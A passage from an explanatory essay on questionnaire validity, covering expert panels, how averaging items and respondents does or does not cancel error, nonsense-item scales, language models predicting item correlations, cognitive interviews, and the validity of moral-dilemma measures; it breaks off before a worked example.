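The experts' judgments agreed with the latent class analysis, and the interview results agreed with the validity estimates, but the two pairs contradicted each other. If anything, the questions the experts disliked were more valid. With only 15 questions, a correlation of .33 could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that expert judgments are misleading, but better evidence against relying on them alone.

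The experts didn't agree much with one another either, with a median correlation of .36 between two experts' ratings. Yan and colleagues suggest that this may have limited how well the ratings could match anything else. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the average of four raters who correlate .36 has a reliability of about .69 by the Spearman-Brown formula. That is high enough for a strong relationship with validity to show up.

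All four experts gave the worst possible rating to one question, which asked how many times the respondent had seen a doctor in the past year and offered a set of ranges to choose from. Its estimated validity was the lowest of the question's three versions, but only slightly, at .40 compared with .41 and .42. Perhaps the experts had found a real fault, but it hardly affected the answers.

The validity estimates also have weaknesses. The estimate for doctor visits relied on a related question about how many prescription drugs the respondent took, but someone can take several drugs and rarely see a doctor. Earlier research that Yan and colleagues review is also more favorable to expert panels. In one comparison, panels found more types of problem than most other methods and were the most cost-effective. In another, questions that experts and other pretesters had flagged also caused problems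 in a real survey.

Kuutila and colleagues tested the 20 items that passed their expert stage by having 225 software professionals answer them. After analysing the answers, they kept 11. All nine discarded items were reverse-worded. The researchers had reversed some items after the experts scored them, so the experts never saw the final wording of some of the discarded items.

Their selection method also did not favor unanimity. They kept items whose scores correlated at least .6 with each expert's total, then chose those that best separated the most generous experts from the least generous. An item that every expert scored the same, such as +5, would have been excluded because scores that don't vary can't correlate with the totals.

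### The case for requiring unanimity

A researcher could still defend Lynn's rule for small panels. The researcher would argue that a competent expert will recognise a sound item, so any objection is a sign of a fault, and that experts know the field well enough to predict how respondents will react. Because item pools are large, discarding a few good items also does little harm.

An expert may object to a sound item because they define the construct in their own way, and a whole panel may approve a flawed one. For example, Thurstone and Chave's sorters agreed closely about the statement that church-going does no harm, but respondents had reasons for endorsing it that the sorters seem not to have considered.

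Experts can foresee some of the unintended reasons behind people's answers, especially if asked to try, but they can rate an item's relevance without doing so. In *PREVis*, Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) developed a scale of how readable people find charts, and asked 31 experts in data visualisation to rate 39 candidate items. They kept every item because each averaged above 3 out of 5. They then held cognitive interviews, in which people talk through their answers, with 11 members of the scale's target population. As a result, they dropped 11 items, reworded others and replaced the term "cluttered" with "crowded" and "messy". The threshold for the expert ratings was low, but the experts had also been asked about relevance, not how readers would interpret the wording.

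Specialised knowledge may even make problems with an item harder to spot. Yan and colleagues review a study of questions about alcohol in which interviews revealed problems the researchers had not expected. These problems came from unusual drinking patterns and local drinking norms, and an expert with ordinary habits could easily overlook them.

Discarding items does little harm only if the losses are spread evenly across the construct. Suppose a construct has a familiar core and a less familiar part, with 20 sound items for each, and each expert approves core items with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.75. If approval must be unanimous, a panel of five will pass about 15 of the core items but only about 5 of the others. The less familiar part's share of the items then falls from half to about a quarter. Messick would call the result construct under-representation, even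 though every surviving item would have a content validity index of 1.00.

Requiring unanimity probably favours blunt items. Few experts would deny that "War is glorious" expresses militarism, but they could disagree about whether "Some wars have left the world better off" does. Without items like the second, a scale may identify enthusiasts for war but poorly measure the attitudes of the many people with more moderate views.

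The rule makes more sense when a survey depends on a single question, as the Roper poll on the Holocaust did, because no other items can offset a mistake. Delaying that poll to deal with one expert's objection would have been much less trouble than the correction that followed.

### Reading a split panel

When a panel splits, the researcher should look at who disagreed and why before counting votes. An expert who dissents on nearly every item, like the two in Kuutila and colleagues' panel, probably understands the task or the construct differently. The researcher can ask that expert, and may need to rewrite the construct's definition instead of the items. If several experts who otherwise agree disagree about one item, its wording is a more likely cause.

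When experts interpret an item differently depending on their background or attitude, respondents may do the same. For example, if officers and peace researchers disagree about what a statement expresses, the researcher should test it on both soldiers and pacifists.

Saris points out that experts left to comment freely tend to notice different things. Their combined comments are therefore more complete, but only one expert may notice a particular fault. If four experts approve an item and the fifth says that night-shift nurses will misunderstand it, the index is .80 and the item passes. The researcher should still ask some night-shift nurses how they understand the item.

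## Can many items and many respondents average the error away?

Some faulty items will get past any panel of experts. Researchers often accept this because they don't depend on any single answer. They might put twenty items to a thousand people and expect the mistakes to cancel out. Whether the mistakes cancel out depends on what they have in common.

### What has to be true of the errors

Each answer can be treated as the sum of the person's attitude and an error. The error is everything else that affected the answer, including a misread word, an unintended reason or a slip of the pen. Averaging a person's answers removes the errors if three things are true:

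- Each item's error has a mean of zero, so the item raises some people's answers by as much as it lowers other people's.
- The errors on different items are independent. Knowing that someone misread one item doesn't help to predict how they will misread the next.
- The errors are unrelated to the construct. Militarists are no more likely than pacifists to misread an item, or to misread it in a particular direction.

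Suppose people's answers to an item have a variance (a measure of how much they differ) of 1, with 0.20 coming from the attitude and 0.80 from error. Averaging each person's answers to *n* such items leaves the attitude's contribution at 0.20, because the attitude is the same in every answer. The independent errors partly cancel out, so their contribution falls to 0.80/*n*. With 20 items, that is 0.04, and the reliability of the average is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or .83.

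Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the general formula in 1910. If *r* is the correlation between any two items, here .20, then:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one item has a reliability of .20, a scale of five such items has a reliability of .56, a scale of twenty has .83, and a scale of a hundred has .96. When all the items have the same variance, Cronbach's alpha is this formula applied to their average correlation.

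Some faults in ordinary items behave like random error. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, list three sources of it. Some respondents have no attitude and pick an answer haphazardly. Others have mixed feelings, or find several positions acceptable, and must settle on one. Others know what they think but can't tell which answer option matches it. If such a person marks 4 on one item when 3 would have done as well, they may mark 2 on another.

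Reliability also depends on who is answering. In data from five American panel studies, Alwin and Krosnick found that older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. If items correlate at .20 among graduates but at .10 among early school-leavers, a 20-item scale has a reliability of .83 in the first group and .69 in the second. The scale would need 45 items to reach .83 among the school-leavers.

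### Evidence from policy opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many Americans had no real opinions on public issues. He thought their answers changed so much between interviews because they were making up answers to satisfy the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the changes were mainly due to flaws in the questions. If Achen was right, averaging each person's answers to many questions should reveal stable opinions.

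Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that averaging many survey items on the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, reduces the error. The more items they averaged, the more stable people's measured positions became. The stability could approach that of party identification (the party people say they belong to). The averages also explained presidential votes much better than single items did, and nearly as well as party identification did.

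If the answers to a single item correlate only .40 between two interviews, and all the instability is random error around an unchanged opinion, the formula predicts that an average of five such items would correlate .77 between the interviews and an average of ten would correlate .87. People whose answers to each question vary a lot between interviews can therefore still have quite firm views.

This is the best evidence that averaging works on real attitudes, and the voting result matters more than the stability result. A habit of agreeing with everything would also make averages stable, but it is hard to see why it would predict which candidate someone votes for. Party loyalty is a more plausible alternative explanation. Voters who answer every policy question the way their party would want will have stable averages and vote as those averages predict, whatever they think of the policies.

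Averaging also works well for policy items. A farmer may support one subsidy for a private reason that is irrelevant to questions about health insurance or the minimum wage. Averaging the farmer's answers across items mostly removes the effect of that special interest and preserves the farmer's general view of government. For the same reason, the average is a poor measure of what the farmer thinks of farm subsidies.

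### A cause that the items share

Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, in *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging*, accept that averaging reduces random error but point out that this argument leaves out systematic error. A bias shared by every item does not cancel, so it makes up a growing share of the score as random error shrinks.

A small change to the earlier example shows this. Each item still has a variance of 1, but now 0.15 comes from the construct, 0.05 from a contaminant that affects every item, and 0.80 from independent noise. The contaminant is unrelated to the construct and might be a tendency to agree, on a scale where agreement always counts towards the construct.

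Two items now have both the construct and the contaminant in common, so their correlation is 0.15 + 0.05 = .20, exactly as before. The variance of an average of 20 items is:

0.15 + 0.05 + 0.80/20 = 0.24

Alpha counts everything the items share as reliable:

alpha = (0.15 + 0.05)/0.24 = .83

The squared correlation between the average and the construct counts only the construct's part:

squared correlation = 0.15/0.24 = .625

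As items are added, the noise shrinks towards zero and the variance of the average approaches 0.20. Alpha then approaches 0.20/0.20 = 1, but the squared correlation can't rise above 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

| Items | Alpha | Share of score variance from the construct | From the contaminant | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | .56 | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| 20 | .83 | 62.5% | 21% | 17% |
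| 100 | .96 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Adding items still improves this scale, since the construct's share rises from 15 per cent with one item to 62.5 per cent with twenty. But the ratio of construct to contaminant stays at three to one however many items are added. The problem can't be seen from alpha, which is .83 for 20 items whether or not the contaminant exists, because the items correlate .20 in both cases. Alwin and Krosnick call it "a grave error to infer validity from reliability".

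The contaminant does the most damage when researchers relate the score to another variable. Suppose that years of schooling are unrelated to the construct but correlate −.60 with the contaminant, because people with less schooling agree more readily. A single item will correlate only −.13 with schooling, which a small study might miss. The average of 20 items will correlate −.27, so the longer scale roughly doubles the false correlation and makes it look more solid.

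### Which reasons cancel

Unintended reasons for answers largely cancel out when each applies to only one item. On a 20-item scale about the church, one person may reject a statement about choirs because they can't sing, and another may accept a statement about architecture because they like old buildings. Neither reason affects the other 18 items. If each item is scored from 1 to 5, totals range from 20 to 100, and a single answer can change a person's total by at most 4 points.

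Error from an unintended reason accumulates across items if the reason shifts the same people's answers in the same direction on many of them. A habit of agreeing does this unless the researcher balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A wish to look respectable also does this, as does a general belief in self-reliance on a scale where every item concerns help for one racial group. Misreadings can accumulate too. If ten items use the phrase "birth control legislation", a person who takes it to mean laws against contraception will misread all ten.

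How much an unintended reason for an answer distorts the score therefore depends on the other items in the scale. The belief that war drives invention affects one answer in twenty if the other items concern conscription, parades and foreign policy, but it determined the whole score on the hypothetical scale whose four items were all about war and technology.

Reasons that look unrelated can also have a common source. An author might write 20 militarism items, each based on a different fact about the benefits of war, such as advances in surgery or the development of canned food. A well-read pacifist will have a different reason for agreeing with each item, but all 20 reasons come from being well read.

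Even when each unintended reason affects only one item, the errors cancel only if some raise the score and others lower it. If each item gives a few different people a reason to agree that has nothing to do with militarism, the errors are independent but their mean isn't zero. The scale may still rank people fairly well, but it will make everyone seem somewhat more militaristic than they are. This bias does little harm to a study that only compares respondents with one another, but it does a good deal of harm if the study reports how militaristic the country is.

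Adding items can strengthen a contaminant. Krosnick and colleagues note that people agree more indiscriminately later in a questionnaire, presumably because they are tired. When a long list uses the same answer options throughout, many people pick a reasonable-looking point and mark it repeatedly. Different people pick different points, which creates consistent differences between their scores.

If lengthening the earlier scale from 20 items to 40 raised the contaminant's share of each item's variance from 0.05 to 0.08 and lowered the noise share to 0.77, alpha would rise from .83 to .92, but the squared correlation with the construct would fall from .625 to .60. A researcher who looked only at alpha would think the longer scale was better.

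Krosnick and colleagues suggest that two or three clear items, written to avoid such biases, may do as well as a long battery. The arithmetic supports this if researchers can find such items. If three items each draw half their variance from the construct and half from independent noise, their average has a squared correlation of .75 with the construct. Averaging the contaminated items can't produce a higher figure, however many there are. But three items can cover only a narrow construct, and a researcher who is wrong about one of them has only two others to compare it with.

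### What more respondents can do

A larger sample reduces the chance that the people who happened to be interviewed differ from the population, but it does not correct a fault in the question that affects everyone who reads it.

Suppose 30 per cent of a country supports a proposal, and 15 per cent of people on each side read the question as meaning its opposite. The survey loses 4.5 points of real support (15 per cent of 30) and gains 10.5 points of false support (15 per cent of 70). It will therefore show about 36 per cent in favour, 6 points too many, however large the sample.

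| Respondents | Typical 95% confidence interval | Chance that the interval includes the true 30% | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% to 45% | 76% | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 33% to 39% | 2% | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 35% to 37% | almost none | 6.0 points |

The smallest survey is the least accurate, but its wide interval usually includes the true value. The largest survey is slightly more accurate, yet the true value almost certainly lies outside its interval. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 respondents would cost a great deal and reduce the typical error by 0.2 points.

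The misreadings would cancel only if there were as many supporters as opponents. They distort the results most when nearly everyone is on one side, as with the Roper question about the Holocaust.

When some people misread a question, a survey measures trends more reliably than levels. If real support rose from 30 to 40 per cent and people went on misreading the question at the same rate, the survey would show a rise from 36 to 43 per cent, which is 7 points instead of 10 but in the right direction. A large sample also makes comparisons between different wordings more precise.

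### Items as a sample

Researchers usually treat the people in a study as a sample from a population. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that they seldom treated their materials this way. An experimenter might show people 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find that they recognised the nouns faster, and conclude that nouns in general are recognised faster than verbs. But the result might depend on the 40 words chosen, and testing more people on the same words would not rule that out. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

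Researchers who ask about a particular statement on war usually want to measure militarism, and they could have used many other statements. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, treats the items as a sample from a universe of items that would have served equally well. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from people, from items and from interactions between the two.

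Suppose a researcher wants a population's average position on a five-point scale. Let V_p be the variance between people, V_i the variance between items (some are easier to agree with than others), and V_r everything left over, including people's reactions to particular items. With N_p people and N_i items, the sampling variance of the average is:

V_p/N_p + V_i/N_i + V_r/(N_p × N_i)

Adding respondents reduces the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. The table uses V_p = 0.30, V_i = 0.25 and V_r = 0.60.

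| People | Items | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.22 points |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.22 points |
| 100 | 20 | 0.13 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.11 points |

A hundred people who answer 20 items give a better estimate than 10,000 who answer five. If the researcher only wants to compare people who all answered the same items, the variance between items (V_i) does not add error, because an item that is easy to agree with raises everyone's score equally. Error still arises when an item affects some people differently from others. Officers may score higher than teachers on a four-item scale because one item mentions military pensions, and interviewing more officers will not remove that difference.

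Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2022) that Clark's complaint still applies to most of psychology. Few researchers give stimuli, tasks and research sites the same statistical treatment as people, though they want to generalise about these too. Yarkoni says this can greatly increase the rate of false positives and often leads researchers to make sweeping verbal claims that have little to do with what their statistics estimated.

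Treating items as a sample gives a more realistic margin of error, but only for the universe of items they came from, which in practice is whatever the scale's writers were likely to think of. If every writer is a peace researcher who has never talked to a soldier, none of them may realise that soldiers read "defence" differently. A hundred more items from the same writers will bring the score closer to the average of everything they would have written, but that average can still differ from the respondent's militarism, just as the contaminated scale stopped at .75. Large pools of test items for AI systems carry the same risk when they come from a single source.

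### The LessWrong opinion surveys

A set of political questions from LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, illustrates these arguments outside academic research. In late 2023 a member offered 20 items for the forum's annual census, four for each of five roughly independent dimensions of ideology. Both the items and the dimensions came from a factor analysis of over 400 statements.

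The census organiser asked whether a short questionnaire of ten items would do. The author advised against using so few because the items usually correlated only .4 to .6 with their factors. The total of four items that each correlated .5 with a factor would correlate .76 with that factor, but the total of two such items would correlate only .63.

These figures agree with the Spearman-Brown formula. If two items each correlate .5 with a factor and have nothing else in common, they correlate .5 × .5 = .25 with each other. Four such items have a reliability of .57, and the square root of that is .76.

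The author was right to want more items, if their errors are independent. But a factor summarizes what the items have in common, including any contaminant they share. If a quarter of the factor's variance came from a contaminant, a total that correlated .76 with the factor would correlate only about .65 with the intended dimension.

The author also described the choice of items for each factor as essentially arbitrary, since other items from the pool could replace them without changing the idea. Generalizability theory rests on this assumption, which means the quality of the whole pool matters more than the quality of any one item.

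Respondents soon found faults in particular items. In the comments on *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), one of them questioned the claim that "to save the environment, people should eat seasonal locally grown food" rather than imports. The respondent asked whether it meant that people who want to save the environment should eat local food, or that everyone should eat it because it helps the environment. Someone who thinks local food is good for the environment, but that people may eat what they like, could accept the first reading and reject the second.

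Another item was "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits." The discussion turned to a news story about Denmark's finance ministry, which had knowingly made short-sighted decisions for political reasons. It wasn't clear whether someone who thought governments typically do this should agree or disagree with the item. The author considered splitting it in a later version but doubted that this would make it easier to answer.

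In the census, 394 people answered the item about costs and benefits. Their average answer was 2.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is about 1.9 to 2.1. This is a precise estimate of how far people disagreed, but it does not show how many thought governments were ignorant and how many thought they were cynical.

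The author changed some punctuation but left the wording alone, because the author had already collected norms for the original versions and the census had partial data. This was reasonable, since new wording would have made the answers hard to compare. But a known fault can stay in a questionnaire for years this way, because each round of data makes the item harder to change.

The ambiguity about local food may not have affected the total score much. The other three items for the same factor were statements that predictions of the end of the world are always exaggerated, that the news should be independent of the government and, reverse-keyed, that the moon landing was faked. Misreading the food item is unlikely to affect answers to these. The harder problem is saying what four such varied items measure together.

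Faults in sentence structure are more likely to accumulate. In February 2024 the author, whose pool had grown to around a thousand items, posted two further opinion surveys on the forum. One respondent reported choosing the middle option whenever a statement joined two claims and they accepted only one, which they said was true of most of the "X because Y" statements.

Such statements are common in the pool. The author, tailcalled, published a long list of items ranked by how strongly they correlate with being on LessWrong rather than on Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for pay. The item "Women don't work in construction because it is unglamorous" has a correlation of .32. A second version, which gives low skill and low pay as the reason, has a correlation of .20.

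A person can reject the first version because some women do work in construction, because the work is glamorous, or because something else keeps women away. One commenter thought that being the only woman on a site might matter more. A less strict reader may agree because few women work in construction and the explanation seems plausible enough.

If some people examine every "because" and others respond to the overall sentiment, this difference in reading will affect every item of this kind. It would act like the contaminant in the algebra, so a thousand items by the same author would make it easier to measure without weakening it. LessWrong's members, who enjoy analyzing sentences, may well differ from paid survey-takers in this way. Part of the apparent ideological difference between the two groups could then come from how they read the items.

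The 2024 surveys had another source of shared error. To find the opinions most typical of the forum, the author chose items using a statistical model that extrapolated from the 20 census answers to the rest of the pool, and warned that the resulting score might be inaccurate. On one item, the model implied that members would not favour fighting bullying. Most did, and the author said the model was wrong. If such a model makes systematic errors, using it to choose more items will add more of the same errors.

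Respondents' patience can also limit the number of items. According to *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024), the general feeling after the 2023 census was that it had too many questions. The organiser cut the detailed politics section to a single item.

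## How to find out what an item measures

Adding items or respondents doesn't remove a fault that the items share, so researchers need evidence about why people answered as they did. Most articles that introduce a scale report its Cronbach's alpha, a factor analysis and some correlations with other measures, but all three can look excellent even when the items are meaningless.

### Scales made of nonsense

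In 2017 the psychologist Andrew Maul published three experiments with questionnaires that nobody could interpret. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) describes these experiments and repeats the main result.

Maul took Carol Dweck's questionnaire about whether people can change how intelligent they are and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." The answers of 400 people had an alpha of .91. Two related factors accounted for 99 per cent of the variance the items shared, and the scores correlated .41 with scores on Dweck's original questionnaire.

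These respondents could still tell which sentences were about change. Maul therefore wrote a second questionnaire in the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text, and a third with no item text, only numbers beside the answer options. Both had an alpha of .96 and one dominant factor. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results by default and not treat them as evidence of validity.

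Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that the items may have measured something after all. Each person may have given "gavagai" a private meaning and used it to answer all eight items. Or people may have found the items meaningless, picked a first answer at random and repeated it to be consistent. Either way, interchangeable items get similar answers, so they correlate. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more troubled if items drawn at random from different questionnaires had fitted together as well.

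Arias and colleagues tested the idea of private meanings with a written probe, an open question about answers people have just given. They gave 610 people the gavagai items and then Dweck's, then asked them whether they had assigned any meaning to "gavagai".

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of respondents | Alpha of the gavagai items | Correlation with Dweck's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | .97 | .94 |
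| Personality | 17.9% | .97 | .65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | .94 | .43 |
| None | 18.7% | .55 | .21 |

Four out of five people had supplied a meaning. Alpha was .92 for the whole sample, which does not reveal that people were answering different questions.

In a second experiment, 548 people rated how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit", described them. Alpha was .89, and a single factor fitted these answers better than it fitted the same people's answers to seven real adjectives about extraversion. A model that divided people into three groups fitted better still. About 51 per cent had scattered their answers, 41 per cent had mostly marked "very inaccurate" and 8 per cent had stayed near the middle, so the apparent trait was a mixture of response styles. Seven meaningful but unrelated statements formed no factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues would have expected.

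The usual statistics can therefore show when items are unrelated, but they can't distinguish an attitude from a private interpretation of the wording or a habit of marking one option. The objection that Maul's items were interchangeable is correct, but it also applies to many real scales, including Dweck's, whose items are all nearly the same question. Another reply to Maul, *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, points out that people also use these statistics to justify questionnaires for holding schools accountable, and argues that validation should consider the intended use.

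### Correlations predicted from the wording

Items can also correlate because of what they mean. Anyone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and a researcher learns nothing from the correlation. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) investigated how much survey research on leadership and work relies on correlations of this kind.

Arnulf and colleagues used computer programs to estimate how similar any two items were in meaning. One program records which words occur together in newspaper and business articles, and uses this to represent each item as a vector, with items of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of .80, although they share no words. Arnulf and colleagues then tested how well the similarities explained the correlations between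 items in four Norwegian surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Variation in the correlations explained by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a finance company | 1,649 | 79% |
| Leadership and motivation, at a research agency | 255 | 53% |
| Leadership and motivation, in the armed forces | 981 | 47% |
| Personality, among business students | 5,332 | 0.4% |

When Arnulf and colleagues added information about which scale each item belonged to, the first three figures rose to 86, 68 and 87 per cent. The model then also reproduced the average correlations between scales exactly, but a regression with a separate term for each pair of scales does this automatically.

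The simpler results also need some caution. The programs could barely distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so in the leadership survey the researchers themselves used theory to decide which correlations should be negative. They correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative ones, but this doesn't reflect the programs' accuracy. They also fitted their equations to the same correlations they were trying to explain.

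Newer language models have largely removed these doubts. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* describes a model that uses only the text of items it has not seen before, with an accuracy of .59 for correlations between items and .84 for the reliability of whole scales. Personality items are no longer an exception. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that AI models predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts. If a researcher can estimate a scale's alpha before anyone has answered it, a high alpha in the survey adds little evidence about the respondents.

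*Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a review of a decade of such research, goes further and argues that surveys often measure how people represent the world in language instead of the world itself. But one of its examples shows that answers can be predictable from text and still reflect facts about the world. A program can predict from text that people who agree with "It is raining" will also agree with "The lawn is wet". Texts connect the two because rain does wet lawns, not because the connection is true by definition, so a program that learns from texts picks up facts along with meanings.

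A program also can't tell from the wording of the items whether a particular employee likes their job, which is what an attitude survey is meant to find out. According to the review, a model could predict a person's next 40 answers to the leadership questionnaire fairly precisely, but only after it had their first four or five answers.

Failed predictions may be the most informative. Arnulf and colleagues' equation predicted from the items' wording that a leader's habit of watching for mistakes would correlate .42 with good outcomes. The actual correlation was .16, so employees' answers contained information about such leaders that the wording did not imply.

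### Asking respondents how they answered

In a cognitive interview, the respondent may think aloud or answer the interviewer's probes. Four probes for the statement that war is an incentive to inventive genius might be:

- "Can you put that in your own words?" This should identify the reader who takes the statement as a lament.
- "What came to mind as you answered?" A historian might mention aircraft and surgery.
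- "How did you choose between 'agree' and 'strongly agree'?" The answer may reveal a habit of avoiding the end options.
- "Could someone who hates war agree with this?" Respondents may think of reasons that the author has missed.

In 1968, C. B. Turner and Donald Fiske judged personality items by whether people reached their answers through an appropriate process, not only by the answers themselves. For example, remembering several quarrels would be an appropriate basis for agreeing with "I often lose my temper", but wanting to finish the page would not.

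Researchers can also hold interviews before they write the items. Gehlbach and Brinkworth, in *Measure twice, cut down error*, did this for a scale of relationships between teachers and students in secondary schools. The term in the research literature was "teacher support", but students talked about teachers who took an interest in their personal lives. Researchers and students both wanted teachers to have high expectations of students. Teachers also cared about students' expectations, but wanted them to be realistic. Teachers and students given the same item about "high expectations" would therefore have answered different questions.

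Interviews take a lot of time, so researchers usually do only a few. If 10 per cent of the population misreads an item, 11 interviews have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9^11). If 5 per cent misread it, the chance is 43 per cent. The interviewer still has to notice the misreading, and one case doesn't show how common it is.

Written probes can reach thousands of people and give an estimate of how common a reading is, but researchers can't ask a follow-up question when a respondent types "just my opinion". It makes sense to interview a few people first to find the possible readings, then use a written probe to count how many respondents give each one.

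### Misreading questions about morality

Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that their truth depends on the standards of a person or culture. Psychologists have tried to find out which view ordinary people take, usually by describing two people who disagree about a moral claim and asking whether both could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. They count "both could be correct" as relativism.

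Bush and Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most people don't understand the question this way. In a 2008 study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, people who condemned firing a gun into a crowded street learned that someone else disagreed. One respondent explained that the other person might be thinking of protecting people from a threat. A respondent who reasons like this can say that both people are correct and still believe in a single objective morality that forbids shooting at random but permits defending others.

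Goodwin and Darley foresaw the problem, so they asked people to explain the disagreement. They excluded 7 of 102 responses because the explanation did not treat the disagreement as a genuine moral one. Bush and Moss reclassified 100 of the same explanations and got a very different result.

| Explanation of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| A difference in moral attitudes, as intended | 41% |
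| Something else, such as different imagined circumstances | 44% |
| Unclear | 15% |

The gap between 7 and 44 per cent shows how much the results of a written probe depend on who classifies the replies. The percentages come from Bush, who was arguing that people misunderstand the question. It would be better to have several coders who don't know what the researchers expect. But even if everyone who gave an unclear explanation had understood the question, 44 per cent would be far too many misreadings.

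The misreadings could also affect the well-known finding that ordinary people are pluralists about the nature of morality. Researchers drew this conclusion because most people give the objectivist answer on some issues, such as racial discrimination, and the relativist answer on others, such as abortion. But people may find it easier to imagine circumstances that would change their mind about abortion than about racial discrimination.

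Rewording the question may not be enough, because ordinary language has no short phrase for the philosophers' distinction. Someone who says that a rude gesture is wrong in one country and harmless in another may only be applying a universal rule against needless insults. Moss argues elsewhere that surveys cannot detect some plausible views of morality, and that qualitative methods have several advantages.

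### Do people know their own reasons?

Probes are only useful if people can report what produced their answers. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to doubt this in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

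Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) had people fill in a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard that secretly replaced some statements with their opposites. When the respondents explained their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking while they do a task, but that their reports are less trustworthy when they have to work out afterwards why they did something. If they are right, thinking aloud is better evidence than a "why" question at the end of a survey, and people should be better at saying what they took a word to mean than what caused them to agree. Neither thinking aloud nor a "why" question will reveal a response style that people don't notice in themselves.

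Researchers can check what people say an item meant to them against their other answers. In the experiment by Arias and colleagues, people who said that "gavagai" meant intelligence answered the two questionnaires almost identically, as expected if their reports were accurate. The check isn't perfect, because people were asked what the word meant only after they had completed both questionnaires. Some may have noticed that their answers matched and concluded that they must have taken it to mean intelligence.

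### Comparing the scores with other measures

Other checks use correlations between measures instead of what people say about themselves. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between a scale and other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation with measures of different constructs. A new militarism scale, for example, should correlate strongly with an established one and weakly with a test of historical knowledge. If it correlates .25 with the established scale and .60 with the knowledge test, it probably measures knowledge.

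These checks take little extra work if respondents can fill in the other questionnaires at the same sitting, but the results depend on the quality of the measures used for comparison. Two forward-keyed scales may correlate only because of acquiescence. Maul's nonsense scale might have passed these checks, since it correlated .41 with Dweck's questionnaire and only .09 with agreeableness and with openness to experience. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring each construct by more than one method, so that a shared method can't create the agreement. Rhemtulla and colleagues likewise want researchers to study behaviour as well as questionnaire answers.

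Researchers can also compare groups that should differ, such as army officers and members of peace societies, but their scores may differ for the wrong reason. Officers probably know more than most people about military inventions, so they could score higher on a scale that measured only that knowledge.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

Psychologists have used all these comparisons to study a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers call approval of pushing him a "utilitarian" answer because, under utilitarianism, the right act is whatever is best overall, counting everyone equally. But a person could also approve because they don't much mind hurting people.

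Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) tested whether such answers reflect impartial concern for the greater good. If they do, people who approve of sacrifices should also care more than others about strangers. In four studies, Kahane and colleagues found almost the reverse:

- People who approved of more sacrifices were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and scored higher on psychopathic traits.
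- They agreed more with the view that it is rational to act only in one's own interest, donated less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole.
- They were no more likely than others to make utilitarian judgements about helping distant people in need or sacrificing one's own interests, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reason for doing so.

Answers to the dilemmas lacked the convergent correlations expected of a valid measure and had some unwanted ones. Kahane and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas have very little to do with a genuinely utilitarian approach to ethics.

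Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and colleagues defended the dilemmas in 2018. They said researchers had called the answers utilitarian because the answers favour the greater good, whatever the person's motive. They also compared groups and found that philosophers who identified as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to approve of the sacrifices. To separate two influences on ordinary people's answers, they used a method called process dissociation.

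The method needs two kinds of dilemma. In one, the harmful act produces the better outcome, for example by saving five lives. In the other, it does more harm than good, for example by killing someone to spare five people a minor injury. Let *U* be the probability that concern for the outcome decides a person's answer. If it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that the person rejects the act because it is harmful. The method assumes that a person moved by neither approves of it. Then:

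share of beneficial harms rejected = (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of pointless harms rejected = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*U* is the second minus the first, and *D* is the first divided by (1 − *U*). The invented figures below are for two people who each approve of half the beneficial sacrifices.

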